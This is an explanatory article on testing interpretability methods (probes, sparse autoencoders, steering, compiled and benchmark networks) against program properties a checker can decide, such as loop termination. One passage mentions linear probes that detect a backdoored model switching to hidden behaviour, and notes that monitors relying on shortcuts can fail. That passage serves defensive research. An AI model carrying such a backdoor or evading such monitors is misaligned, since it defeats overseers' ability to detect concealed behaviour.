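# Testing interpretability claims against program properties that a checker can decide

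## Program checkers and interpretability methods

Interpretability research studies what information a neural network's internal numbers carry and how that information affects the output. Program verification tools establish facts about software, for example that a loop always ends or that two threads never write to the same memory at the same time. To combine the two fields, a researcher uses a checking tool to label each program in a collection, gives the same programs to a language model, and tests whether an interpretability method can find the labelled property in the model's internal state.

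Program properties are useful for testing interpretability claims because the true answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, and a tool can often find them. Whether a loop ends is one example. When the claim is that a direction inside a model represents honesty or sarcasm, the labels come from human judgement or from another model, and nobody can look up the true answer.

### A loop that sometimes ends

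*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche et al., 2026) uses a C program from the benchmark of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The program contains the line `while (x != 0) x = x - 2;`, where `x` is a 32-bit unsigned integer that may start at any value.

If `x` starts at 6, it runs through 4 and 2 to 0, and the loop stops. Any even start 2k reaches zero after k subtractions. If `x` starts at 7, it runs through 5 and 3 to 1, and the next subtraction would give −1, which an unsigned integer cannot hold. C wraps the result modulo 2³², giving 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. Because 2³² is even, wrapping keeps odd numbers odd, so `x` never reaches zero. It cycles through all 2³¹ odd values forever.

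"Always terminates" is a claim about every starting value, so a single odd starting value makes it false, even though the loop ends for half of all starting values. Language models often get this wrong. Bayer and colleagues gave 14 models a set of verification tasks and had one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, classify the wrong answers, including its own. Of the 136 cases where a model had missed a failure to terminate, Claude attributed 66 to confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate". On this loop, Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, described the wrapping correctly but still concluded that the value would reach zero.

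If the 2 is changed to a 1, the loop ends from every starting value, after at most 2³² − 1 steps. The two versions are a minimal pair, because they differ by one character and have opposite labels. Renaming `x` to `remaining` is a semantics-preserving edit, because it changes the text but not the behaviour. Both kinds of edit will help show whether a method has found the property or only something that tends to appear with it.

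A program terminates if "every path finally reaches the end of the program" (SV-COMP, *Call for Participation*). A termination bound is a number, or a formula in the inputs, that the step count never exceeds. For example, the loop above has the bound x/2 when x starts even. A bound implies termination and also limits how long the program runs. A program is type safe if no operation ever receives a value of a kind it cannot handle, such as a piece of text as the divisor in a division. A program with several threads is race free if, whenever two threads may access the same memory location concurrently and at least one access is a write, all the accesses are atomic, meaning that nothing can interrupt them halfway.

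All four properties are checkable, meaning that a tool can prove they hold for at least some programs, though no tool can be guaranteed to do so for all.

### Why a checker must sometimes give up

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure H existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. D would then run forever if p stops, and stop if p runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it runs forever, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Determining whether a program stops is called the halting problem, and computer scientists call a question with no such general procedure undecidable.

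The undecidability of halting extends to other properties, such as whether a program has a data race. If we add a data race after the last line of a race-free program, the new program has a race exactly when the original reaches its end, so a perfect race detector would solve the halting problem. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general theorem that every property of what programs compute is undecidable, except the trivial ones that all programs have or none has.

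A verifier is sound if it never confirms a property that a program lacks, and complete if it confirms the property for every program that has it. For termination or race freedom in general, no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to return an answer. Most designers give up the guarantee of an answer, so their tools return "unknown" when their methods or time run out. SV-COMP's scoring favours that choice. A tool scores 0 for "unknown", 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly found violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a missed bug, which the rules label "unsound analysis". The organisers set the penalties so that a tool answering at random would finish below zero.

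Undecidability is less of an obstacle in practice than it may sound, because it concerns programs with unlimited memory. The loop above has only 2³² possible states, so a tool could try them all. With larger programs, the difficulty is the number of states. Type checkers avoid undecidability in another way. They enforce rules about how the text of a program fits together, which an algorithm can always check, but they reject some programs that would have run without error. For example, a line that adds a number to a list breaks the typing rules even if it is in a branch that never executes.

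A verdict is more useful when it comes with a witness, which is evidence that a second tool can check. For a violation, the witness is typically a failing execution. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the C verifier of that name, describes these witnesses as traces of statements and variable values, with the thread schedule added for concurrent programs. A counterexample to termination is an infinite run, which cannot be written out in full. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) explains the usual solution, a "lasso", which consists of a finite path to some state and a cycle that returns to it. From `x = 7`, our loop's lasso is a cycle of 2³¹ steps with no path before it. The fact that `x` stays odd on every pass is a much shorter witness that the loop never terminates.

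When the property holds, the witness is often an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For termination, it can be a ranking function, a quantity that never drops below zero and shrinks with each pass. In the version of the loop that subtracts 1, `x` is a ranking function.

Witnesses do not yet cover every verdict. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition supported no format for evidence that a program is free of races. It did support a format for evidence that a program terminates, but the validators' results did not count towards the score. For both of these properties, which are defined above, the positive verdict is harder to establish than the negative one, and it lacks a second check.

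### What a verdict guarantees

The oracle in an experiment is whatever decides the label. Oracles vary considerably in strength, and papers on code models use nearly every kind. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest by what we can conclude when an oracle reports that a property holds.

| Oracle | If it reports "holds" | If it reports "fails" | On the x − 2 loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | True for the inputs someone tried | A real failure, if the test can observe one | 6 passes; 7 runs until someone stops it |
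| Execution trace | Exact, step by step, for one run | Exact for that run | A repeated state proves that this run never ends |
| Heuristic static analyser | An informed guess from patterns in the code | A warning that may be false | May mistake the loop for an ordinary countdown |
| Type checker | No type errors in any run, if the type system is sound | The text breaks the rules; the program might still run | Accepts it, since C's types do not cover termination |
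| Sound verifier | True for every run | Reliable once a validator confirms the witness | Returns "fails" or "unknown", never "holds" |
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the formal definitions | The same, given a proof of the opposite | Accepts a proof that odd values never reach 0 |

The order changes if the goal is to show that a program fails. A single crashing test proves a failure, whereas a static analyser's warning may be a false alarm. Tests are worse at checking termination than almost any other property, because a run that has not finished yet looks the same as one that never will.

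Some tools give stronger or weaker evidence depending on how much of a program's behavior they cover. Symbolic execution, which Bayer and colleagues use to produce training data, runs a program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs and tracks the conditions that lead to each path. Its result is close to a verifier's if it covers every path, but if it stops early, the researcher has a large set of traces.

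Even a machine-checked proof, the bottom row of the table, holds only relative to a formal definition of the programming language, and Beyer and Strejček write that clear formal semantics are "painfully missing" for C and Java. Verifiers are also software and have bugs. "Ground truth" in this field therefore means a label with a known kind of guarantee, and it is worth checking which kind in each case.

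### Reading a model's activations

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits its input into tokens, which in code are items such as `while`, `x` and `!=`. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to the values in that list. A layer first computes h′ = h + Attn(h), where the attention step moves information between tokens. It then computes h′ + MLP(h′), where a small network transforms each token's list separately (notation from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The running total is called the residual stream. Its numbers and the other intermediate values of the computation are called activations. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d dimensions, which is why interpretability researchers talk about directions.

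*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to explain these numbers. One is to take the network apart and work out what each piece does, and the other is to start from a concept and look for the piece that corresponds to it. Checkable properties fit most naturally into the second approach, since the concept and its labels exist before anyone examines the model.

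The basic interpretability tool here is the linear probe. The researcher runs the model over programs labelled by whether they have a property and saves the activation h at some layer and token. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b, without changing the model, so that the score w·h + b is high for programs with the property and low for the rest. If the probe also works on new programs, the activation contains information about the property that a weighted sum can extract.

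Papers report that success as accuracy or as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three terminating programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-terminating ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The terminating program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC is useful when one label is much more common than the other. Bayer and colleagues note that the property holds in roughly 80% of tasks in SV-COMP's full collection. A probe that always answers "holds" would therefore get about 80% accuracy there but an AUROC of 0.5.

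High scores have a well-known weakness: the probe may have learned the task by itself. To label parts of speech, for instance, a probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb without any grammar in the activations, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The standard check comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained a second probe to predict those tags. Only memorising can succeed at that. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. On activations from ELMo, a language model of 2018, the numbers were:

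| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network did almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3 accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but clearly lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

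For code, the obvious counterpart is to give each variable name a random type. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates a representation that genuinely encodes the property. That claim seems too strong for programs, setting aside cases where the name is unknown.

Variable names such as `count`, `total` and `num_items` suggest an integer type, while `a` and `tmp` do not. The suggestive names probably lie close together in activation space, so a linear probe could learn from a few of them that counter-like names go with integers and apply this to the rest, yet fail to memorise a thousand random label assignments. The probe would then have high selectivity even though it was predicting types from names.

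A cue like that is a shortcut, because it correlates with a property without determining it, and the control has to target it specifically. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The probes beat that control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. With programs, one could shuffle labels only among those of equal length or those that share variable names.

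A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels to approximate each activation h as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a list of coefficients z, and a decoder uses them to compute the approximation ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. Dictionaries for a model's middle layers are commonly four to eight times as wide as the activation, so an SAE trained on activations of 4,096 numbers per token can have 32,768 features.

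Researchers use labels afterwards, to look for the feature that fires on, say, non-terminating loops. With 32,768 candidate features and a few hundred programs, some feature will match the labels by chance, so researchers have to choose the feature on one set of programs and score it on another.

### Changing them

Probes and SAE features show what an observer can read from a model's activations, but testing whether the model's output depends on a direction requires intervening on them. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and lets the computation continue. The direction may be a probe's weights, an SAE feature, or the average activation on programs that terminate minus the average on programs that do not. One can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it.

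An interchange intervention changes a model's activations using values the model produced on another input. For example, a model might correctly answer that the x − 1 loop always ends and that the x − 2 loop does not. The experimenter then repeats the x − 2 run, but at one layer replaces the part of the activation that lies along the candidate direction with the corresponding part from the x − 1 run. If that direction carries the model's conclusion about termination, the answer should flip from "no" to "yes". Copying from a different loop that also does not always end should leave the answer unchanged. Without this second test, a direction that merely disrupts the model could pass.

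### Four claims

Faithfulness is the degree to which an interpretability claim matches what the model represents and uses. Papers that report having "found" a program property in a model may be making any of four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. A probe can decode the property from the activations.
2. A probe can decode it beyond shortcuts, so that it still succeeds when names, length and other surface cues no longer give the label away.
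3. Changing the direction changes the output.
4. The model ordinarily uses that direction when it deals with the property.

If most non-terminating programs in a collection contain `while (1)`, a probe that detects those characters could score 95%, and the first claim would be true. Minimal pairs would expose this probe, because those characters don't distinguish the x − 1 loop from the x − 2 loop. Semantics-preserving edits test for the reverse error, in which the probe's answer changes although the program's behaviour has not.

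For some purposes the first claim is enough. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect when a model with a planted backdoor switches to its hidden behaviour, with an AUROC above 99%. Such a monitor needs to raise the alarm at the right time, but it doesn't need to explain how the model arrives at the behaviour. However, a monitor that relies on a shortcut will fail once the shortcut stops working.

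The third claim does not imply the second, although it is stronger evidence about how the model works. If a model's answers about termination depend on whether a loop contains `while (1)`, steering along the direction for those characters will change the answers, even though the direction represents text rather than termination.

The third claim is about what a direction can do, while the fourth is about what it does in normal operation. A large push may move the activation to a value it never normally takes, and Barez and colleagues warn that steering can work through unintended pathways or disturb several features at once. Interchange interventions are better evidence because both values come from real runs, though the model might still never produce that combination itself. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. If removing a direction leaves the answers unchanged, the model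 may never have used that direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

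## The case for program properties as test targets

In March 2025, Sanchez-Stern and Tondwalkar of dmodel published a post about an experiment on nullability, which is whether a variable may hold no value. They noted that researchers had already extracted representations of natural-language concepts from models, and said they could "think of no better place" to apply the same techniques than formal methods, the mathematical study of what programs do. They argued that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can extract many abstract properties using tools from a century of programming language theory. They also had reason to expect a positive result, since a model that could not tell when a value may be missing would struggle to write even basic code.

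In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) called programs with precise formal semantics a promising direction for understanding language models. A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what each command in a programming language does.

### What an oracle adds

A probe needs a rule that assigns labels, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can only probe for concepts they have defined precisely enough to build good data. Honesty is hard to define that precisely, and two careful annotators may disagree about whether a tactful omission is dishonest. When a checker can decide whether every run of a loop ends, no annotator is needed to label that property. Researchers still use judgement to choose which property to study, but not to label individual examples.

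Program properties are also easy to label in large numbers. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, ran two models as coding agents, which read files, edit them and run tests over dozens of steps. After every edit, software checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed its tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a test that used to pass now failed. They gave each saved activation the labels of the latest edit, which produced 22.4 million labelled activations.

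That number overstates the variety, though. The agents made 79,480 edits in 22,714 runs, so even if we count every run's starting program separately, each evaluated program accounts for about 220 activations. Three of the four labels also come from test runs, which are a weak oracle however many labels they produce.

Another advantage is that many labels attach to exact places in the code. In Python, `value = table.get(key)` sets `value` to an entry from the table or to `None`. If the next line is `if value is None: return 0`, then `value` may be `None` where that line reads it, but not on the lines after it. A type checker therefore gives the same variable different labels at these two positions, and a probe that only recognises the name must get one of them wrong.

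Some properties are also hard to recognize from a program's text. Consider `while (x != 0) x = x - k;`, with `x` still a 32-bit unsigned integer. The loop terminates for every starting value of `x` exactly when k is odd, because repeatedly subtracting an odd k takes `x` through every value, including 0, while subtracting an even k keeps an odd `x` odd. With k = 3 and `x` starting at 1, the loop stops after 2,863,311,531 steps, though it looks as if it will never stop because the first subtraction jumps past zero. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) describes termination as requiring reasoning about structure and control flow "beyond pattern matching".

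Jin and Rinard chose a property that never appears in the text. They trained a model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training example showed the grids before and after the program ran but not the grids in between, which the researchers could compute by executing the commands one at a time.

Finally, a researcher can edit a program, for example by changing a loop, and rerun the checker to get the new label, if the checker can decide it. By contrast, if someone softens one word in an evasive answer, a person has to judge again whether the answer is honest. Jin and Rinard edited the language itself. In one variant, the command for turning right moved the robot forward instead. They executed the same programs under the new rules to get a second set of correct labels for unchanged text.

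### A prediction that can fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) calls an interpretability claim falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. Suppose a researcher claims that a direction w in a model represents "this loop always ends", with a positive score w·h + b meaning yes. The researcher reads the activation h at the loop's last token. Most language models process text from left to right, so an earlier activation cannot reflect a step size that comes later.

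The claim then makes three predictions:

- `while (x != 0) x = x - 2;` gets a negative score.
- `while (x != 0) x = x - 1;` gets a positive score.
- `while (remaining != 0) remaining = remaining - 2;` gets a negative score.

So the verdict must respond to the change of step but not to the change of name. The table shows possible results for many such programs. Claim 1 is that a probe can decode the property, claim 2 that shortcuts alone don't explain the probe's success, claim 3 that changing the direction changes the output, and claim 4 that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

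| Result | Likely explanation | Refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the step flips the verdict correctly, and renaming does not flip it | The direction may track termination | None |
| Both edits flip the verdict | Names contribute to the score | Claim 2 |
| Neither edit flips the verdict | The direction tracks something the loops share, such as `while` | Claim 2, and claim 1 on these pairs |
| Only renaming flips the verdict | The direction tracks names | Claim 2, and claim 1 on these pairs |
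| Changing the step leaves the score the same, but the model answers correctly about both loops | The model gets its answer from elsewhere | Claims 2 and 4, and claim 1 on these pairs |
| Copying this part of the activation from the x − 1 run into the x − 2 run leaves the model's answer at "no" | The direction does not control the answer by itself | Claim 3 |

The restriction to these pairs matters because a direction that classifies both versions of each loop the same way is right about exactly one of them. Its accuracy on the pairs is therefore 50%, however well it does on an ordinary collection of programs.

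Renaming variables is a fair test only of claims about program behaviour. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes, a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced, and activation along a direction for the name `x` should change when the variable is renamed.

The model may also fail the renaming test. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) uses edits that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming types, but lead code models to predict the wrong type. If a model changed its answer about a loop when `x` was renamed `remaining`, a direction whose reading changed too would be a poor guide to whether the loop terminates, but it might still be an accurate guide to how the model reaches its answer. The oracle would then refute claim 2 but would not settle claim 4.

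### Passing is weaker evidence than failing

A direction that only detects the digit 1 would make all three predictions correctly. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem with a hypothetical translation model, trained on data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and telling which requires examples of female doctors or of males who aren't doctors.

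For loops, we can separate the candidates by varying the condition along with the step:

| Condition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x != 0` | Always ends | Does not always end | Always ends |
| `x >= 3` | Always ends | Always ends | Always ends |
| `x >= 0` | Never ends | Never ends | Never ends |

The loops in the last row never end because an unsigned integer is never negative. A digit detector fails because it gives the same answer for every loop in a column, and a detector for odd numbers also fails. A detector for the condition alone fails on the first row. A direction has to reflect the combination of step and condition to get all nine right.

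Even then, other explanations remain. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024) points out that no edit to a program changes exactly one of its properties, and uses edits that change as few as possible. Replacing 2 with 1 also changes how many steps the loop takes and whether `x` stays odd. Additional pairs can rule out some of these other explanations, but not all of them.

Passing by chance is easier to guard against, because a test can use more programs. If a feature's three verdicts were independent coin flips, it would pass one set of three predictions with probability 1/8, and five such sets with probability 1/32,768. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features would then contain, on average, one feature that passed all five by luck. With ten sets, the expected number falls to about 0.00003. Real features' verdicts are not independent coin flips, so this is only a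 rough guide to how many programs a test needs.

The researcher should also set a numerical threshold for passing before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a researcher who does this cannot quietly weaken a claim that misses the threshold. The paper rejects probe accuracy as a threshold because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. That objection is weaker here, since the researcher fixes the direction before making the test programs and trains nothing on them.

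### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

The usual way to interpret a feature is less demanding. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate the feature most and describes what they have in common. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, labels features this way and treats the labels as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names. But Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

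Suppose the twenty examples that activate a feature most strongly are all loops that always end. "Terminating loops" fits them, but "loops that count down" or "loops with a step of 1" might fit them too. If all twenty examples fit all three descriptions, we can't use them to tell the descriptions apart. We can use the x − 2 loop, but it will never appear among the twenty if the feature is inactive on it.

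People also find patterns readily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for 25 coordinates of the model's activations, in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and in 14% of random groups of sentences. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that the model uses that direction as a unit. The patterns may well have been real, since sentences that lie far along any direction tend to resemble each other.

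*Semantic Regexes* (2025) scores feature descriptions with standard measures, including whether an evaluator can use a description to tell activating examples from random ones. Random examples are easy to reject. Most random text contains no loop, so the description "terminating loops" could score well for a feature that responds to every loop. A minimal pair is a much harder test because the negative example differs from the positive one by a single character.

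Natural language has an approximate version of the renaming test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studies features whose labels describe content. Such a label implies that the feature will respond however that content is written, so the study counts how often these features fail to fire on sentences in other languages, scripts or wordings. The test is approximate because someone has to judge whether a paraphrase has exactly the same meaning, whereas consistently renaming a variable to a name the program does not already use provably leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

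Board games offer the best evidence that known correct answers improve evaluation. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The rules determine the board after each move, so the researchers could define properties such as "there is a knight on f3" exactly. For chess, 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares gave 768 such properties.

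For each property, the researchers found the feature that predicted it best and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of the feature's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Coverage, the average of these scores over all properties, was 0.48 for the trained chess model and 0.11 for a copy with random weights. The scores for reconstructing whole boards from features were 0.85 and 0.01, respectively. Testing features against these properties thus distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* reports that some common interpretability metrics fail to do this. The tests also showed that dictionaries of 8,192 features were better than dictionaries of 4,096, although older measures had rated them equal.

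### From code to other concepts

None of these researchers claims that a method that works on code will also work on honesty. Karvonen and colleagues restrict their measures to chess and Othello, and say that developing comparable ones for natural language is a significant challenge. Jin and Rinard state their conclusion for their own setting, where programs have no loops or branches. Sanchez-Stern and Tondwalkar report that models develop an internal concept of nullability as they grow and train for longer, but their stated aim is to understand models while the models write code.

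Code may also be an unusually easy case. Silva and colleagues suggest that training on execution traces, and on feedback from compilers and tests, encourages models to encode program properties. Training provides no equally exact signal about honesty, so a model might represent honesty differently from program properties.

A failure on code would be more informative, but only if the model has the information. If a model cannot answer questions about termination, a method that finds no termination direction may be correct. Karvonen and colleagues had reason, independent of their autoencoders, to expect the chess model to track the board. It predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, and Karvonen had already recovered the board from its activations with a linear probe.

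## The case that the ground truth must be about the model

A verifier establishes a fact about the program in the prompt, but an interpretability claim is about the network that processes the prompt. For example, a proof that `while (x != 0) x = x - 2;` does not always end contains no information about any network. Critics of the approach therefore argue that a verifier's results cannot serve as the ground truth for interpretability claims.

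If a probe reports "always ends" for this loop, the probe may be bad, or it may have accurately read a wrong answer encoded in the network's activations. Mistral Large 3, for example, concluded that the value in this loop would reach zero. A probe that reported "always ends" from Mistral's activations would contradict the verifier but could still have read those activations correctly.

A probe's agreement with the verifier is also ambiguous. In loops of the form `while (x != 0) x = x - k;`, termination depends only on whether k is odd. Any network that can repeat the code must encode the digits of k. If each digit has its own direction, a linear probe can learn positive weights for the odd digits and negative weights for the even ones. The probe will then correctly classify every loop with a one-digit step, even though the rule linking odd steps to termination exists only in the probe's weights.

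The critics want test cases where researchers know the right answer about the network itself. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that validating a procedure for checking explanations requires testing whether it accepts true explanations and rejects false ones, but nobody knows the true explanations for the models people care about.

### Networks built around a known algorithm

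One solution is to write the algorithm first and turn it into a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select positions and average their values, as attention does.

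One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler works out which values each variable can take, translates each step into a ready-made MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 coordinates, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions. A researcher therefore knows where each variable is and which layer writes it.

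Lindner and colleagues propose running probes on such networks to compare the results with a computation that researchers fully understand. In this example, the input has its own coordinate for the letter x, so a linear probe for the marks would succeed before the network had computed them. Labels taken from the text alone could not reveal this problem, because they would be the same at every layer.

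Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer coordinates. The network for counting x's worked about as well with 6 coordinates as with 14.

A compressed network for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as those of the original compiled network. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the outputs pointed in the same direction. The compressed network seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled one used a separate coordinate for each possible position. After a small amount of training, the source program was only a partly correct description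 of the network. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

Gupta and colleagues trained networks from scratch while forcing them to follow a known algorithm. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, each with a known circuit, which is the set of components and connections that performs the task. During training, they made the same interchange intervention in the network and in the algorithm, and penalised the network if the outputs differed.

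An earlier version of this training never tested the components outside the circuit, and they ended up performing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty that applies when swapping an outside component's activation changes the output. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both tests every time on validation data. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the compiler's did.

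Because the circuits were known, the researchers could score five methods for finding them. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found the two about equally good.

The forced training may have influenced that ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. They also found that setting components outside the known circuits to zero, instead of swapping in values from another input, did change the output. They acknowledge that those circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

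For these reasons, they seem to go too far when they describe the benchmark as a worst case and conclude that a method which fails on it will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. A method that fails because of unusually small gradients might work on a network with ordinary ones. Lindner and colleagues allow for this for compiled networks, noting that some methods may rely on features that only real models have.

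When researchers train a network in the ordinary way, they don't know which algorithm it learned. They can impose a known algorithm instead, but then the network may not resemble an ordinary one. This trade-off is hard to avoid, and researchers still accept the second problem. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses compiled RASP programs.

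### Known functions and shared tasks

Another approach tests only the step in which a person or a language model describes what a component does. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions that imitate parts of a network. One function maps countries to their capitals but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The method under test chooses inputs, receives the outputs, and produces a description or a piece of code.

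Since the researchers wrote the functions, they can score the answers. For numeric functions, they run the method's code on inputs from −128 to 128 and count a success if the mean squared error is below a tenth of the function's mean square. For functions on words, a language model must use the description to pick the function's real input–output pair from three candidates.

The best method, a language model that ran its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local exceptions, such as the South American countries. The 48% figure is for 2023 language models, so it is a poor guide to what current ones can do. The benchmark also cannot test claims about where or how a network represents something, because it gives the method no activations to examine.

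*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods on pretrained language models, using shared tasks and scoring rules. One track of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

In 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Running the textbook algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32. To test a method for finding the carry in a network, Mueller and colleagues take the activation features that the method identifies as the carry, copy their values from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25, and check whether the network also outputs 32. The method's score is the percentage of such swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output.

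On multiple-choice questions, one variable was the position of the correct answer. The scores for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, were:

| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| Directions trained to maximise the score (distributed alignment search) | 79% |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 56% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48% |

Across the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary coordinates.

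The addition results show the limits of this approach. In Gemma, every method scored at chance when looking for the carry. The methods may have failed, or Gemma may add numbers without computing a carry in this form. The textbook algorithm is a hypothesis about the network, so a failed match has the same two explanations as a probe's disagreement with a verifier. Mueller and colleagues, following Gupta and colleagues, scored methods against a known circuit only on a model they trained to contain one.

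### Proofs about a whole network

A correct explanation of a network should let us predict the network's behaviour without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then measured how much computation the proof needed and how close the bound came to the true accuracy.

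They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

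Each proof consists of a procedure C that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that C(M) ≤ accuracy(M) for every network M of this design. Running C on a trained network gives a certified lower bound on its accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof must assume the worst case.

Given the input 50, 12, 41, 30, the network answers at the last position, and its final output depends on a weighted average over the four positions. Gross and colleagues use this to show that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 41, 41, 30, it is also right on the original input. The simpler inputs have the same largest and last numbers as the original, introduce no new numbers, and contain at most three different ones. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead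 of its fourth power.

Even shorter proofs replace exact calculations with approximations that the explanation justifies, such as treating attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. The table gives averages over all 151 networks, with the compute each proof needs rounded to a power of 2.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
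| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without a better way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input and loses less than five percentage points, so the explanation has clearly captured something real.

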